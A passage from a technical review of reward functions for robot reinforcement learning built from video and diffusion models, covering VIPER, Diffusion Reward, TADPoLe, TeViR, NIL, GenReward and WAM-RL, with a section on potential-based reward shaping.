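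Adversarial imitation has improved since then. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) combined a discriminator-like reward with a learned model of how the robot's actions change what it observes. The robot uses this model to plan several steps ahead, and every part of the system keeps learning from the robot's attempts. In under 40 minutes, a real robot arm learned from scratch to pick up and place an object, with no reward labels, demonstrated actions or simulation. The best saved policy succeeded in 82% of attempts and the final one in 68%. Without planning, the best policy succeeded in 16%, and with neither planning nor the learned model, the system never succeeded.

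The gap between the best and final policies shows that some instability remains. The gap was wider for pushing a block, where success fell from 100% to 62%. Even so, the 2023 argument that adversarial rewards are too unstable for practical use is now weaker.

### Results on 28 tasks

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks from three benchmarks. They compared it with agents trained on the benchmark's task reward and with two versions of AMP, one with its discriminator trained on videos of a single task and the other on videos of many tasks. For VIPER's agents, they used the task reward only to measure performance.

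| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of expert videos | VIPER against the task-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies) | 15 | Agents trained on the task reward | About equal by the end of training |
| Atari | 7 | Agents trained on the task reward | Close |
| RLBench (simulated robot arm) | 6 | A motion planner with full knowledge of the scene | Better |

VIPER clearly outperformed AMP. The researchers suggest that a discriminator trained on one task can memorise the first frames of the expert videos and use them to recognise the agent. This would explain why the AMP version trained on many tasks did better than the single-task one. But AMP was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was designed for measurements of joints and limbs, usually alongside a task reward, and here it had to learn from pixels with no task reward.

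VIPER often learned more slowly at first than the task-reward agent, even where it eventually matched that agent's performance. A task reward can give credit for any movement in the right direction, even a clumsy one that no expert would make. A video model trained only on experts assigns low probability to most of what a beginner does, and its training gives it little basis for ranking one kind of failure above another.

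On RLBench the order was reversed, and VIPER did better than the agent trained on the task reward, because that reward is sparse. The arm must complete a long sequence of movements before it receives any task reward, so the agent rarely had a success to learn from, whereas VIPER gave a reward at every frame. To get this result, the researchers had to give the video model only every fourth frame, because at the full frame rate its rewards favoured motionless policies.

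The RLBench comparison is also uneven, since VIPER's agent benefited from 100 demonstrations per task and the agent with the task reward had none. A reward learned from demonstrations can beat a sparse reward without them, which is useful to know when a robot has recordings but no coordinates. The comparison doesn't show whether VIPER is the best way to use those recordings.

The expert videos for the 22 Control and Atari tasks came from agents trained on the hand-written task reward, so VIPER recovered, from video alone, behaviour that a reward had already produced. The results show that video can carry enough information to teach a task, but they don't show how well the method would work with recordings of people.

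The researchers also tried the reward on a combination of robot arm and task that was missing from the training videos, as an early test of how well such rewards generalize.

### Which parts of the method matter

Escontrela and colleagues varied three parts of VIPER on the Control tasks, including the exploration bonus. Without the bonus, the policy's behaviour collapsed, and giving the bonus more weight improved performance. This fits the coin example, in which likelihood alone rewards a single repeated behaviour.

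Later evidence on the bonus is more mixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* describes XIPER, an extension of VIPER that first translates the agent's frames into the visual style of the expert videos. Without the bonus, agents did better on some of the three Control tasks tested but much worse on the running cheetah. A bonus weight of 1 gave the most consistent results, but the best weight evidently depends on the task.

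The number of earlier frames the model sees also mattered. With none, the reward would be the probability of each frame by itself, and an agent could score well by holding one highly probable pose. Performance was still poor with one earlier frame but improved markedly with two, probably because two frames show how fast things are moving as well as where they are. Longer windows tended to help further but slowed training.

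The third was the type of video model. The researchers replaced VideoGPT with a MaskGIT model of similar size, which fills in many of a frame's codes at once over several rounds. The resulting agents were clearly worse, possibly because MaskGIT's likelihoods are noisier. MaskGIT also needed up to eight passes to score a frame that VideoGPT scores in one, which made computing rewards about eight times slower and reinforcement learning as a whole about two and a half times slower. A reward model has to score every frame the agent produces, often millions of them, so a model that generates good video may still be too slow to provide rewards.

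### Later tests by other groups

Other researchers have since used VIPER's reward, with less success than the original results would suggest. In *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers*, Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024) chose it over a discriminator because adversarial training is unstable. They had only ten expert recordings for each of nine Control tasks, compared with VIPER's 50, and found that the reward alone did not reliably teach good behaviour. They use it to supplement a training signal from a model that infers the expert's missing actions. The reward guides the policy in situations that the recordings do not cover.

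Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. They gave every agent the same learning algorithm, the benchmark's sparse reward and an RND bonus, and added different learned rewards. Without a learned reward, the agents succeeded in 56.8% of attempts on 12 Meta-World tasks and 74.6% on four ManiSkill tasks. Adding VIPER's reward lowered success to 39.9% on Meta-World and 40.9% on ManiSkill.

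An added reward can do harm in this way because it arrives at every step. If it favours the wrong behaviour, it can outweigh a success reward that the agent rarely receives. This result is consistent with VIPER's better performance on RLBench, where the agents with the likelihood reward had no task reward for it to outweigh, and the agents they were compared with had no demonstrations.

Li and colleagues tested VIPER against their own method, DiTaR. They used the same weights for all the learned rewards on each task, so VIPER might have done better with its own weights. However, they retrained VIPER on expert videos of the same tasks and kept its original settings. In a separate test, they used each learned reward to label 150 demonstrations on a real robot arm and trained policies on the labelled recordings. The policy trained with VIPER's labels succeeded in 16.7% of 30 attempts, compared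 with 83.3% for DiTaR's.

Like VIPER, DiTaR measures how well the latest frames fit a model of the task, but it rewards the agent for the change in that measure over the last four steps. An agent therefore gets little reward for staying in a situation that already fits well, much as potential-based shaping gives no net reward for leaving a state and returning to it. On several tasks, agents learned faster from the change than from the measure itself. DiTaR also compares compressed features chosen to reflect the task instead of the whole picture. It reached 94.3% success on Meta-World and 87.5% on ManiSkill, but with ordinary features its Meta-World success dropped to 67.2%.

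The argument for such features is that a likelihood reward also depends on things other than how well the agent acts. Li and colleagues altered expert Meta-World videos and measured how VIPER's reward changed. Shuffling nearby frames, which disrupts the motion, lowered it by 10.2%. Heavily changing the lighting, which leaves the motion intact, shifted it by 49.7%, and turning the camera by 8 degrees shifted it by 40.9%. On videos from a real-robot dataset, repeating frames so that the action stalled raised the reward by 7.0%, presumably because repeated frames are easy to predict.

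## Rewards from the confidence and denoising of diffusion models

Diffusion models often generate better video than VIPER's transformer, but computing a likelihood reward with them is slow, so researchers have based rewards on other quantities. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2023) uses the model's confidence about the next frame. A later method adds noise to the agent's own frames and measures how a text description of the task changes the model's denoising.

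### Turning confidence into a number

Huang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on expert videos and had it generate the next frame several times from the same recent frames. When those recent frames showed expert behaviour, the generated frames were much alike, with an average similarity of 0.94 on SSIM, which scores identical images as 1. The average fell to 0.90 when a quarter of the robot's actions were random and to 0.83 when all of them were. The model was trained on these same expert videos, which may explain some of the difference.

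The entropy reward expresses this variety as a number. As in VIPER, a VQ-GAN first turns each frame into a grid of codes, here 8 × 8. The diffusion model reads the codes of the two latest frames, fills the grid for the next frame with random codes, and replaces them with more plausible ones over ten denoising steps. The reward is the negative of the entropy:

entropy reward = −H = average of ln p(z | c)

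Here c stands for the recent frames and z for a next frame that the model itself generates. The exact value of ln p(z | c) would require a sum over every denoising path that could have led to z. Huang and colleagues instead use a variational bound, a quantity that a program can calculate path by path and that cannot exceed the true value on average:

ln p(z⁰ | c) ≥ average of ln [p(z⁰, z¹, …, z^T | c) / q(z¹, …, z^T | z⁰, c)]

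In this formula, z⁰ is the finished frame and z¹ to z^T are its increasingly noisy versions. The numerator is the probability that the model's denoising follows this path, and the denominator is the probability that adding noise to the finished frame would produce those versions. The researchers generate one frame per time step and use its path to estimate the entropy reward.

The raw values vary widely between tasks, so the researchers standardise them by subtracting the mean over the expert videos and dividing by the standard deviation. A reward of 0 means the situation is as predictable as an average moment in an expert video, and −1 means it is one standard deviation less predictable.

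### A predictable situation is not a correct step

The entropy reward doesn't depend on which frame actually comes next. Suppose the gripper is on the drawer handle and the model considers three outcomes possible. Before standardisation, the two kinds of reward would be:

| What happens next | Model's probability | Likelihood reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer slides out | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
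| Nothing moves | 0.08 | −2.53 | −0.38 |
| The gripper slips off | 0.02 | −3.91 | −0.38 |

The likelihood reward drops as soon as the gripper slips. The entropy reward is the same in all three rows because it is an average over what the model expected. The published algorithm computes this reward before the environment returns the next frame, so an action can affect only the entropy rewards of later steps.

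A mistake therefore lowers the entropy reward only if it makes the model less certain about what comes next. After the slip, the recent frames show an open gripper beside a shut drawer. If the expert videos never show this, the model's predictions will probably spread out and the reward will fall. But if the model is still confident, the reward stays high even though the drawer is shut.

The figure of −0.38 is also an average over possible generated frames. With one sample per step, the reward in this example would be −0.11 nine times out of ten and much lower the rest of the time. This noise seems to help. When Huang and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising, agents learned less well. When they averaged four samples, training stalled for a while before recovering, and reward computation slowed from about 86 frames per second to 46. They suggest that a noisy reward encourages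 exploration, though they tested this on only two tasks with three runs each.

### How much of the reward comes from the video

The entropy reward is one of three terms in the reward that the agent receives:

r = (1 − α) × entropy reward + α × exploration bonus + sparse task reward

The exploration bonus is random network distillation (RND), one of the two bonuses that VIPER uses. On nine of the ten tasks, the bonus has a weight of α = 0.95 and the entropy reward has a weight of 0.05. On the tenth, in which a robot hand turns a pen, α is 0 because a large bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen.

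The weights don't directly give each term's share of the total reward, because the size of the RND bonus changes during training. But the video model's reward is standardised, so a moment one standard deviation less predictable than the expert average lowers the agent's reward by 0.05, while success adds 1. The RND bonus drives most of the exploration, and the video model narrows down where the agent explores.

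The video model helps even at this low weight. On two difficult tasks with a robot hand, agents did best with α at about 0.95. They did much worse with α = 1, which removes the video model, and with values low enough to make the bonus unimportant. Huang and colleagues suggest that when the bonus is too small, the agent gets stuck in behaviour that is predictable but not good enough.

Removing the sparse task reward also sharply reduced performance. Diffusion Reward therefore helps the agent find successful behaviour faster but, unlike VIPER, needs a separate signal that the task has succeeded. A simulator can easily provide this signal, but a robot with only a camera would need a success detector.

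### Results on ten simulated tasks

Seven of the ten tasks come from Meta-World and include pulling a lever and fitting a nut onto a peg. The other three come from Adroit, a benchmark in which a many-jointed robot hand opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. A script produced 20 expert videos for each Meta-World task, and trained policies produced 50 for each Adroit task. The videos had no task labels.

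Huang and colleagues compared Diffusion Reward with five alternatives: the sparse reward alone, RND, the adversarial method AMP, VIPER, and VIPER with standardised rewards. Every agent used the same learning algorithm and received the sparse reward. Diffusion Reward beat the best alternative by 38% on Meta-World and 35% on Adroit, averaged over five runs. The advantage was large on the Adroit door and hammer tasks. On easy tasks such as reaching for a point, agents made progress with the sparse reward alone.

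VIPER did worse than both RND and AMP. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of its log-likelihoods, which varied greatly and could outweigh the exploration bonus. Standardising them helped, but VIPER still did worse than Diffusion Reward. The same difference in scale may have hurt VIPER in the later tests by Li and colleagues.

In two door tasks, the entropy reward dropped instead of rising as the task neared completion, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of predicting how a door moves.

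Their tests with real robots were much smaller. In one, they recorded 20 videos of a robot arm and hand at a table, ten with a person steering the robot to pick up a bowl and ten with random movements. A model trained on the expert videos gave them higher rewards than the random ones. This was an easy test, because random movements look nothing like picking up a bowl.

In the other test, the researchers trained a reward model on 50 expert videos of a gripper pressing a button. They used it to add rewards to existing recordings and then trained a policy on those recordings, with no further practice on the robot. The policy pressed the button more reliably than one trained with VIPER's rewards, including in a position that was not in the recordings. Neither test involved a real robot learning by trial and error. (The researchers also used the rewards on simulated tasks that were missing from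 the expert videos, with some success.)

### Likelihood against entropy

Diffusion Reward and VIPER differ in their video model and in the quantity they use as a reward. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues tested all four combinations on the Adroit door and hammer tasks. Results were better with the diffusion model than with the transformer, and better with entropy than with likelihood.

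They also scored expert videos of the Meta-World tasks without training any agents. VIPER's likelihood rewards were clearly lower for new expert videos than for those in its training data, although the robot performed equally well in both. Entropy rewards for the new videos stayed close to the best level. This is probably because likelihood depends on every code in the actual frame, so if the drawer handle is a little to the left of where it was in the training videos, many codes become less probable. Entropy depends only on how concentrated the model's predicted probabilities are, so the reward can stay high even when the prediction is slightly off.

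This tolerance can extend to poor behaviour. On Adroit, the diffusion model gave imperfect attempts higher rewards than the transformer did, which is the opposite of what a reward for expert behaviour should do. The entropy reward is also random, which complicates the comparison. When Huang and colleagues removed the randomness, performance declined much as it did when they used likelihood with the same diffusion model. Some of entropy's advantage may therefore come from noise that helps exploration rather than from confidence being a better measure of skill.

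A third option is to predict what a successful robot would do next and check whether the agent did it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, object that likelihood, entropy and similar rewards mainly evaluate the generator or the endpoint it predicts, when a policy needs feedback on how the robot actually moved. Their model, trained only on successful attempts, predicts how the compressed features of the image should change over a short interval. The reward compares this predicted change with the real one:

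r = a·m − 0.3(1 − m)

Here a is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, and m is 1 if they are equally large and falls towards 0 as their sizes diverge. A step of the right size in the right direction gets a reward of 1. If the step is half as large, m is 0.5 and the reward is 0.35. A robot that stalls gets about −0.3, and one that moves the drawer the wrong way at normal speed gets −1. The entropy reward would not penalize a stall as long as the model remained confident. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward reduced reward hacking and separated successes from failures better than rewards based on estimated progress.

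### Denoising the agent's own frames

All of these methods need videos of successful behaviour in the agent's own environment or a similar one. Luo, He and colleagues (2024) tried to do without such videos in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*. Their method, TADPoLe, uses an unchanged copy of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures from the internet. The user describes the desired behaviour in a phrase such as "a person kneeling".

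After each action, the program renders the new frame and adds random noise ε₀ to it. The diffusion model then estimates this noise twice, once with the phrase (ε_text) and once without (ε_plain). The reward combines two quantities:

alignment = ‖ε_text − ε_plain‖²

reconstruction = ‖ε_plain − ε₀‖² − ‖ε_text − ε₀‖²

r = symlog(2000 × alignment) + symlog(200 × reconstruction)

The function symlog(x) compresses large values. It is ln(1 + x) for positive x and −ln(1 − x) for negative x. For example, an alignment of 0.0005 and a reconstruction of 0.001 give ln 2 + ln 1.2, or about 0.88.

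Alignment measures how much the phrase changes the model's estimate. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that the change is larger when the noisy picture contains something that matches the phrase, because the model then changes the picture to fit the phrase better. Reconstruction measures whether the phrase makes the estimate more accurate, which they treat as a sign that the pose looks natural. Unlike the entropy reward, both quantities depend on the frame the agent produced.

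The method works only with a moderate amount of noise. With too little, the picture is still clear enough for the model to denoise it almost without the phrase. Too much noise removes all trace of the pose, so a matching frame gets about the same reward as any other. The researchers chose noise levels between 400 and 500, on a scale where 1,000 leaves only noise.

A single image also shows little about movement. A person who appears to be in mid-stride may be walking forwards, walking backwards or standing on one leg. For tasks such as walking, Luo and colleagues therefore replaced the image generator with AnimateDiff, a text-to-video model, and added noise to windows of up to eight consecutive frames. The reward for a frame is the average over the windows that contain it. This variant needs more noise, between 500 and 600, because the model can use neighbouring frames to fill in details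 missing from each one.

### What TADPoLe taught

The researchers trained simulated humanoids and dogs with these rewards alone and measured their performance with the benchmark's task reward. The strongest comparable baselines were rewards that use the models CLIP and ViCLIP to score how well an image or video matches a text.

| Behaviour | TADPoLe | CLIP or ViCLIP reward | Trained on the task reward |
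|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 254 | 247 | 288 |
| Humanoid walking | 146 | 26 | 275 |
| Dog walking | 60 | 15 | 280 |

For standing, an image generator never trained on images of the environment provided nearly as good a reward as the benchmark's own task reward. For walking, the dog scored only about a fifth as high as it did with the task reward. With a reward program written by GPT-3.5, which had access to the dog's speed and joint positions but not to images, the dog scored 63.

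No task reward exists for behaviours such as kneeling, so Luo and colleagues asked 25 people to judge one video per method. For the humanoid, 64% said TADPoLe's video matched "a person kneeling", compared with 48% for the CLIP reward. For "a dog standing", the figures were 84% and 16%. When the raters saw the two methods side by side, between 62.5% and 87.5% found TADPoLe's movement or pose more natural, depending on the behaviour. With so few raters and one video per method, only the larger differences are informative.

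Results also varied greatly between runs. TADPoLe averaged 146 on humanoid walking over five runs, but 226 over three runs in a separate comparison with the same settings. In that comparison, removing the symlog function reduced the score to 5. Luo and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the fresh random noise at every step. They also warn that the agent may match the noun in a phrase and ignore the verb, so a dog given the prompt "dog walking" could just stand still.

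For 12 Meta-World tasks, the researchers added a sparse success reward to TADPoLe's. Agents succeeded in 42.2% of attempts, compared with 20.8% for agents with the CLIP reward. But agents that received only the sparse reward succeeded in 50.6%, so adding TADPoLe's reward lowered the average, as adding VIPER's did in the tests by Li and colleagues. TADPoLe's reward raised success at opening a door from 0 to 40% but lowered success at closing a window from 93% to 30%.

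### Adapting the video model with a few examples

Internet videos show a video model what opening a drawer looks like in general, but not how a particular simulated arm moves. In a follow-up, *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 25 expert videos for each of seven Meta-World tasks and compared several ways of using them to give the model some of this missing information.

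The most direct is to continue training AnimateDiff on the new videos. A cheaper one, which needs no video, teaches the model the robot's appearance from 20 still images. The researchers also trained a small separate video model, with about 109 million parameters, and combined its noise estimates with those of the unchanged AnimateDiff. Their preferred version of this is "inverse probabilistic adaptation":

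ε = ε_large + w(ε_large,text + g·ε_small,text − ε_large)

The estimate starts from the large model's prediction for the video without text. Both models' predictions with the text then shift it, where w sets the size of the shift and g sets the small model's weight. In the original method, the small model provides the starting point. Luo and colleagues think the inverse form works better for new tasks because the large model handles unfamiliar instructions better.

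They turned each adapted model into a reward the same way TADPoLe's video variant does and trained agents on nine tasks, seven of which did not appear in the expert videos.

| Video model behind the reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Small model only | 30.2% |
| AnimateDiff, further trained | 31.0% |
| AnimateDiff, unchanged | 39.8% |
| Combination, small model leading | 40.2% |
| AnimateDiff, adapted with still images | 44.0% |
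| Combination, AnimateDiff leading | 68.3% |

The combination led by AnimateDiff had some success on every task, and it reached a similar average (65.2%) with a different large video model. But for walking, the model adapted with still images did best, scoring 175 with the humanoid and 118 with the dog, compared with 93 and 89 for the combination.

These averages come from three runs per task, and individual runs often succeeded almost always or almost never. The comparison also did not include an agent trained with only the sparse reward. In the 2024 experiments, which used the same learning algorithm and number of training steps, such agents averaged 67.4% success on the same nine tasks. The best adapted model therefore roughly matched the sparse reward alone on average. Its clearest gain was again in opening a door, where agents using it succeeded in 65.6% of attempts and agents with only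 the sparse reward never succeeded.

### When an added reward is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) never changes which policies are best, whatever number the potential Φ assigns to each situation. Potential-based rewards like this would have stopped the boat from circling for points.

The reason is that the added rewards cancel out. Over an episode that starts in s₀, their discounted sum is

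[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total added reward depends only on the starting state, which the policy cannot influence. (If the episode ends, the potential of the final state must be 0.) All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of added reward guarantees this.

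The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example of a bicycle moving along a row of positions towards a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If a designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the two steps give 2 − 4 = −2, the same as under the original reward.

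No reward in Diffusion Reward or TADPoLe has this form. The entropy reward favors predictable situations, and the agent receives it again at every step it stays in one. Suppose the agent finds a place where the model is one standard deviation more confident than in an average expert moment. With a weight of 0.05 and γ = 0.99, staying there for 100 steps gives a discounted return of about 3.2, more than a single success reward of 1. Success is worth more if the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step while the drawer stays open. TADPoLe also rewards the agent at every step for a frame that matches the text.

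The exploration bonus does not qualify either, because it rewards unfamiliar situations themselves, not a change in a potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the classical guarantee also requires a potential that stays fixed over time, while novelty diminishes during training. In practice, the bonus therefore becomes less of a problem late in training.

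Researchers could fix this by using the entropy reward as the potential Φ and rewarding the agent for changes in it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theory to rewards that depend on more than the current situation, as exploration bonuses do, and describes ways to convert any added reward into a form that leaves the best policies unchanged. However, the guarantee that the best policies stay the same doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds them. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of a potential-based reward depends on the agent's initial estimates of future reward and on the task reward, and that adding a constant to the potential can make it more effective. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler added rewards that lack this guarantee.

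Potential-based shaping also cannot help when the video model is the only source of reward. Since the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, an agent with no other reward would have no reason to open the drawer rather than leave it shut. Shaping preserves the best policy for a task reward that already exists, such as the success signal in Diffusion Reward. VIPER replaces the task reward, so its best policy is the one that maximises the video model's reward plus the bonus.

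## Rewards from matching a generated video of the task

VIPER and Diffusion Reward score the agent's video a frame or two at a time, without a picture of the finished task to compare it with. A video generator can supply that picture. Given a photograph of a shut drawer and the instruction "open the drawer", it produces a goal video, a short clip in which the drawer opens. The agent earns more reward the more closely its video resembles the clip.

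### From an instruction to a reward

Most of these systems follow the same steps:

1. The program records the scene before the attempt, with a camera or from the simulator.
2. A video generator receives this first frame and the instruction, and produces the goal video.
3. The agent attempts the task while the camera keeps recording.
4. Another network reduces both videos to features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the frames show.
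5. The similarity of the two sets of features becomes the reward, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

The comparison makes sense only if the two videos line up in time. The drawer might open in three seconds in the generated video, while a robot moving carefully takes ten. If the program compares the videos frame by frame, the robot loses reward for opening the drawer slowly, even if it does so correctly. The program could instead compare each of the robot's frames with the generated frame it most resembles, but single frames don't show whether the drawer is opening or closing. It could also sample the same number of frames from each video and compare the two samples as wholes.

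The generated video also has to match the robot's viewpoint and body. If the camera in the video drifts to one side, the whole picture shifts, while the view from the robot's fixed camera stays the same. Many generators draw human hands better than grippers, and the two look different even when the drawer moves the same way.

The usual measure of similarity between two lists of features, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

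cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two lists of features is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An unchanging background can dominate it. Suppose the first feature describes the table and walls and is always 10, and the second is 1 for an open drawer and −1 for a shut one. The cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 99/101, or about 0.98, even though the drawer is open in one and shut in the other.

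### Eight frames from three cameras

*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) stays close to this recipe. For each of 11 Meta-World tasks and two tasks on a real robot arm, the researchers recorded 30 expert videos from each camera position, and they trained a text-to-video diffusion model on the recordings. In simulation there were three cameras, one to the left, one above and one close to the object. At the start of an episode the model generates eight key frames for all the views together. The reward at each step is

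r = s + 0.125h + g + exploration bonus

where s is a weighted average of the cosine similarities in the different views, measured against the goal frame that matches best, and h is the number of that frame, counting from 0. The term g is 1 if the current picture resembles the last goal frame closely enough, and 0 otherwise. The bonus is random network distillation again.

If the robot's picture matches frame 2 with a similarity of 0.9, the robot earns 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 before the bonus. The same similarity to frame 4 earns 1.4. To stop the robot from skipping ahead, the program lets it match only frames up to a marker, which advances by one each time the robot's picture is similar enough to the latest allowed frame. A robot that pulls on the drawer before gripping the handle therefore gets no credit for the later frames.

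Without any task reward, TeViR's agents learned all eight Meta-World tasks in this comparison, though not always to 100% success. Agents failed on most of these tasks within two million steps when trained with VIPER's reward, Diffusion Reward without its success signal, or a score for how well the attempt matched a text description. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to policies that converge on behavior only roughly resembling the goal video. On the real robot, they added a success signal from an image classifier and let a person intervene during training. The policies reached 100% success on both tasks, compared with 65% and 90% with the success signal alone.

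The generator had seen expert videos of these same tasks from these same cameras, so its goal videos are close to expert recordings adapted to a new starting position. These videos are useful, but they give little evidence of what an agent could learn from a generator trained on internet video. The researchers also designed the reward partly by hand, setting a similarity threshold and three camera weights for each simulated task. The reward for opening a drawer relies mostly on the close view (weighted 0.7, against 0.2 for the view from above), while the reward for closing a window relies on the view from above.

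### Walking without motion capture

A generator not trained on the robot's environment is a harder test. *NIL* (Albaba, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses commercial and open video generators without further training. It renders one picture of a simulated robot, removes the background, and gives the picture to the generator with a prompt that names the robot and says it is walking while the camera follows. Because the picture already shows the robot, the generator draws the right body. The simulator's camera also follows the robot, and the program compares the two videos at a fixed rate of several simulation steps per generated frame.

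The reward has three parts:

R = −α‖z_goal − z_agent‖ + β × overlap + γ × smoothness

Here z_goal and z_agent are features of the latest eight frames, extracted by a network trained to recognise human actions. The overlap is the area shared by the robot's silhouettes in the two videos, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. If each silhouette has 1,000 pixels and they share 800, the overlap is 800/1,200, or 0.67. The smoothness part penalises high joint torques and speeds, abrupt changes of action, sliding feet and a tilting torso, and gives a small reward for keeping a foot off the ground for a while.

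Albaba and colleagues trained a humanoid with different parts of the reward. They measured its walking with the benchmark's task reward, on which the expert scores 400, and with its distance from motion-capture recordings of walking.

| Parts of the reward | Task reward | Distance from motion capture |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 396.1 | 46.4 |
| Video features and overlap | 382.4 | 44.9 |
| Video features only | 369.6 | 56.8 |
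| Smoothness only | 363.6 | 93.5 |
| Overlap only | 328.4 | 101.6 |

The first column overstates how well the method works, because even poor walking scores well. A robot trained on smoothness alone, with no video, scores 363.6, even though it fails to walk straight and makes needlessly large leg movements. The second column shows the video's contribution more clearly, since the robot's motion is about half as far from a person's when the video is used.

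The humanoid scored 396.1 with a goal video from Kling, 370.8 with one from OpenAI's Sora, and 366.5 with one from Stable Video Diffusion, which produced only 24 frames. The score with Stable Video Diffusion is three points higher than the score with no video.

Albaba and colleagues also compared their method with the adversarial method AMP, which was trained on 25 motion-capture demonstrations and given a reward for walking at the right speed. With one generated video per robot, their method scored about the same as AMP on the Unitree H1 humanoid (396 against 394) and higher on the Talos humanoid (353 against 231) and a four-legged robot (361 against 287). It scored lower on a smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1 (357 against 393), where AMP's gait also looked more natural. So for walking, a generated video can replace motion capture on some robots. However, the smoothness terms already account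 for much of the performance on walking, and none of the experiments involve handling objects.

### Whole videos, key frames and the task reward

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, loosened the match between the two videos much further. Their system, GenReward, uses CogVideoX, a general video generator, which they trained further on robot footage. For the main Meta-World experiments, this footage came from Bridge, a collection of real-robot recordings. One goal video, generated from the prompt "pick up the blue fork", guides a simulated arm of a different make that has to pick up a puck.

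GenReward adds two rewards to the environment's own:

r = 0.01 × whole-video similarity + 0.00001 × reaching measure + environment's reward

For the first, the program samples 16 frames from the agent's history and 16 from the goal video, encodes each set with the generator's own video encoder, and takes the cosine. For the second, CLIP picks the goal frame that best fits the instruction. A pair of networks, F and B, then estimates how likely the agent is to reach that frame:

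reaching measure = F(s, a, z) · B(z)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and z is the features of the key frame. The product should be large if taking action a in situation s tends to lead to the goal later. The researchers train F and B on the agent's experience during its first 100,000 steps and then freeze them. Unlike whole-video similarity, the measure depends on the action, so it can be higher for one movement than for another from the same position.

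With the environment's dense reward included, the returns were:

| Meta-World task | Dense reward alone | With GenReward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a puck out of a bin | 398 | 822 |
| Picking out of a hole | 193 | 582 |
| Placing on a shelf | 154 | 814 |

These figures are returns, which can rise without the robot succeeding more often. In the drawer task from the first section, an arm that rests on the handle for all 256 steps of an episode collects about 1,430 points while the drawer stays shut. Wang and colleagues also report success rates for two tasks, using a different learning algorithm. Success rose from 60% to 90% for opening a door with a robot hand, and from 25% to 85% for reaching a point with a sparse reward and limited training.

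The size of the gains is hard to explain from the formula. The program adds the two extra rewards only once every 128 steps, about twice in an episode. A cosine can't exceed 1, so whole-video similarity adds at most 0.01 each time, while a dense Meta-World reward can add several points at every step. The reaching measure has such a small weight that it would have to be in the tens of thousands to matter. Yet returns fell when the researchers removed either term on the pick-and-place task. Until someone repeats the comparison with more training runs, the returns are better evidence that GenReward helped in these experiments than that it helped because of the goal videos.

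### Rewarding a robot for carrying out its own prediction

In the systems so far, the video model stays outside the policy. Policies like the one by Guo and colleagues combine a video part, which predicts the next moments, with an action part, which turns the prediction into movement. *WAM-RL* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the prediction as a very short goal video. After the robot moves, the program compares what the camera recorded with what the video part had predicted, and the action part's reward is their similarity:

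r = similarity(predicted frames, recorded frames)

This solves most of the alignment problems, since the prediction starts from the robot's current view, shows the robot's own body and covers the same few moments. But the reward measures only how well the action part carries out the prediction. If the video part predicts that the gripper will miss the handle and close beside it, an action part that does the same earns full reward. Qian and colleagues therefore also keep training the video part on the robot's successful attempts. This requires a separate way to identify successes, which here is the simulated benchmark.

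On LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks with household objects, the original system succeeded in 68% of attempts. An existing reinforcement-learning method that trains only the action part raised this to 78%, and WAM-RL raised it to 82%. On a harder task, watering plants, the success rates were 19%, 18% and 22%, respectively. Qian and colleagues conclude that long tasks require training both parts, but the plant-watering results are weak evidence for this.

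They also compared ways of measuring similarity on the watering task, including optical flow, which estimates how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame.

| Reward for the action part | Success |
|---|---|
| None (original system) | 19% |
| Pixel error | 21% |
| Optical flow | 19% |
| V-JEPA 2 features (from video) | 17% |
| DINOv2 features (from images) | 16% |

Optical flow gave the largest gap between the average rewards of successful and failed attempts, but pixel error trained a slightly better policy. Qian and colleagues suggest that pixel error suits the video part, which also learned by predicting pictures, and that it penalises unusual actions more heavily.

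The two-point gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Qian and colleagues give neither the number of attempts nor the number of training runs. With 100 attempts per policy, two equally good policies with success rates near 20% would differ by at least two points about three times in four. A two-point gap would be twice its standard error only with roughly 3,200 attempts per policy, even ignoring variation between training runs. Still, the measure with the clearest separation brought no visible benefit in this comparison. A reward that sorts finished attempts correctly may still not guide an agent through the steps that lead to success.

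### Tracking the object instead of the picture

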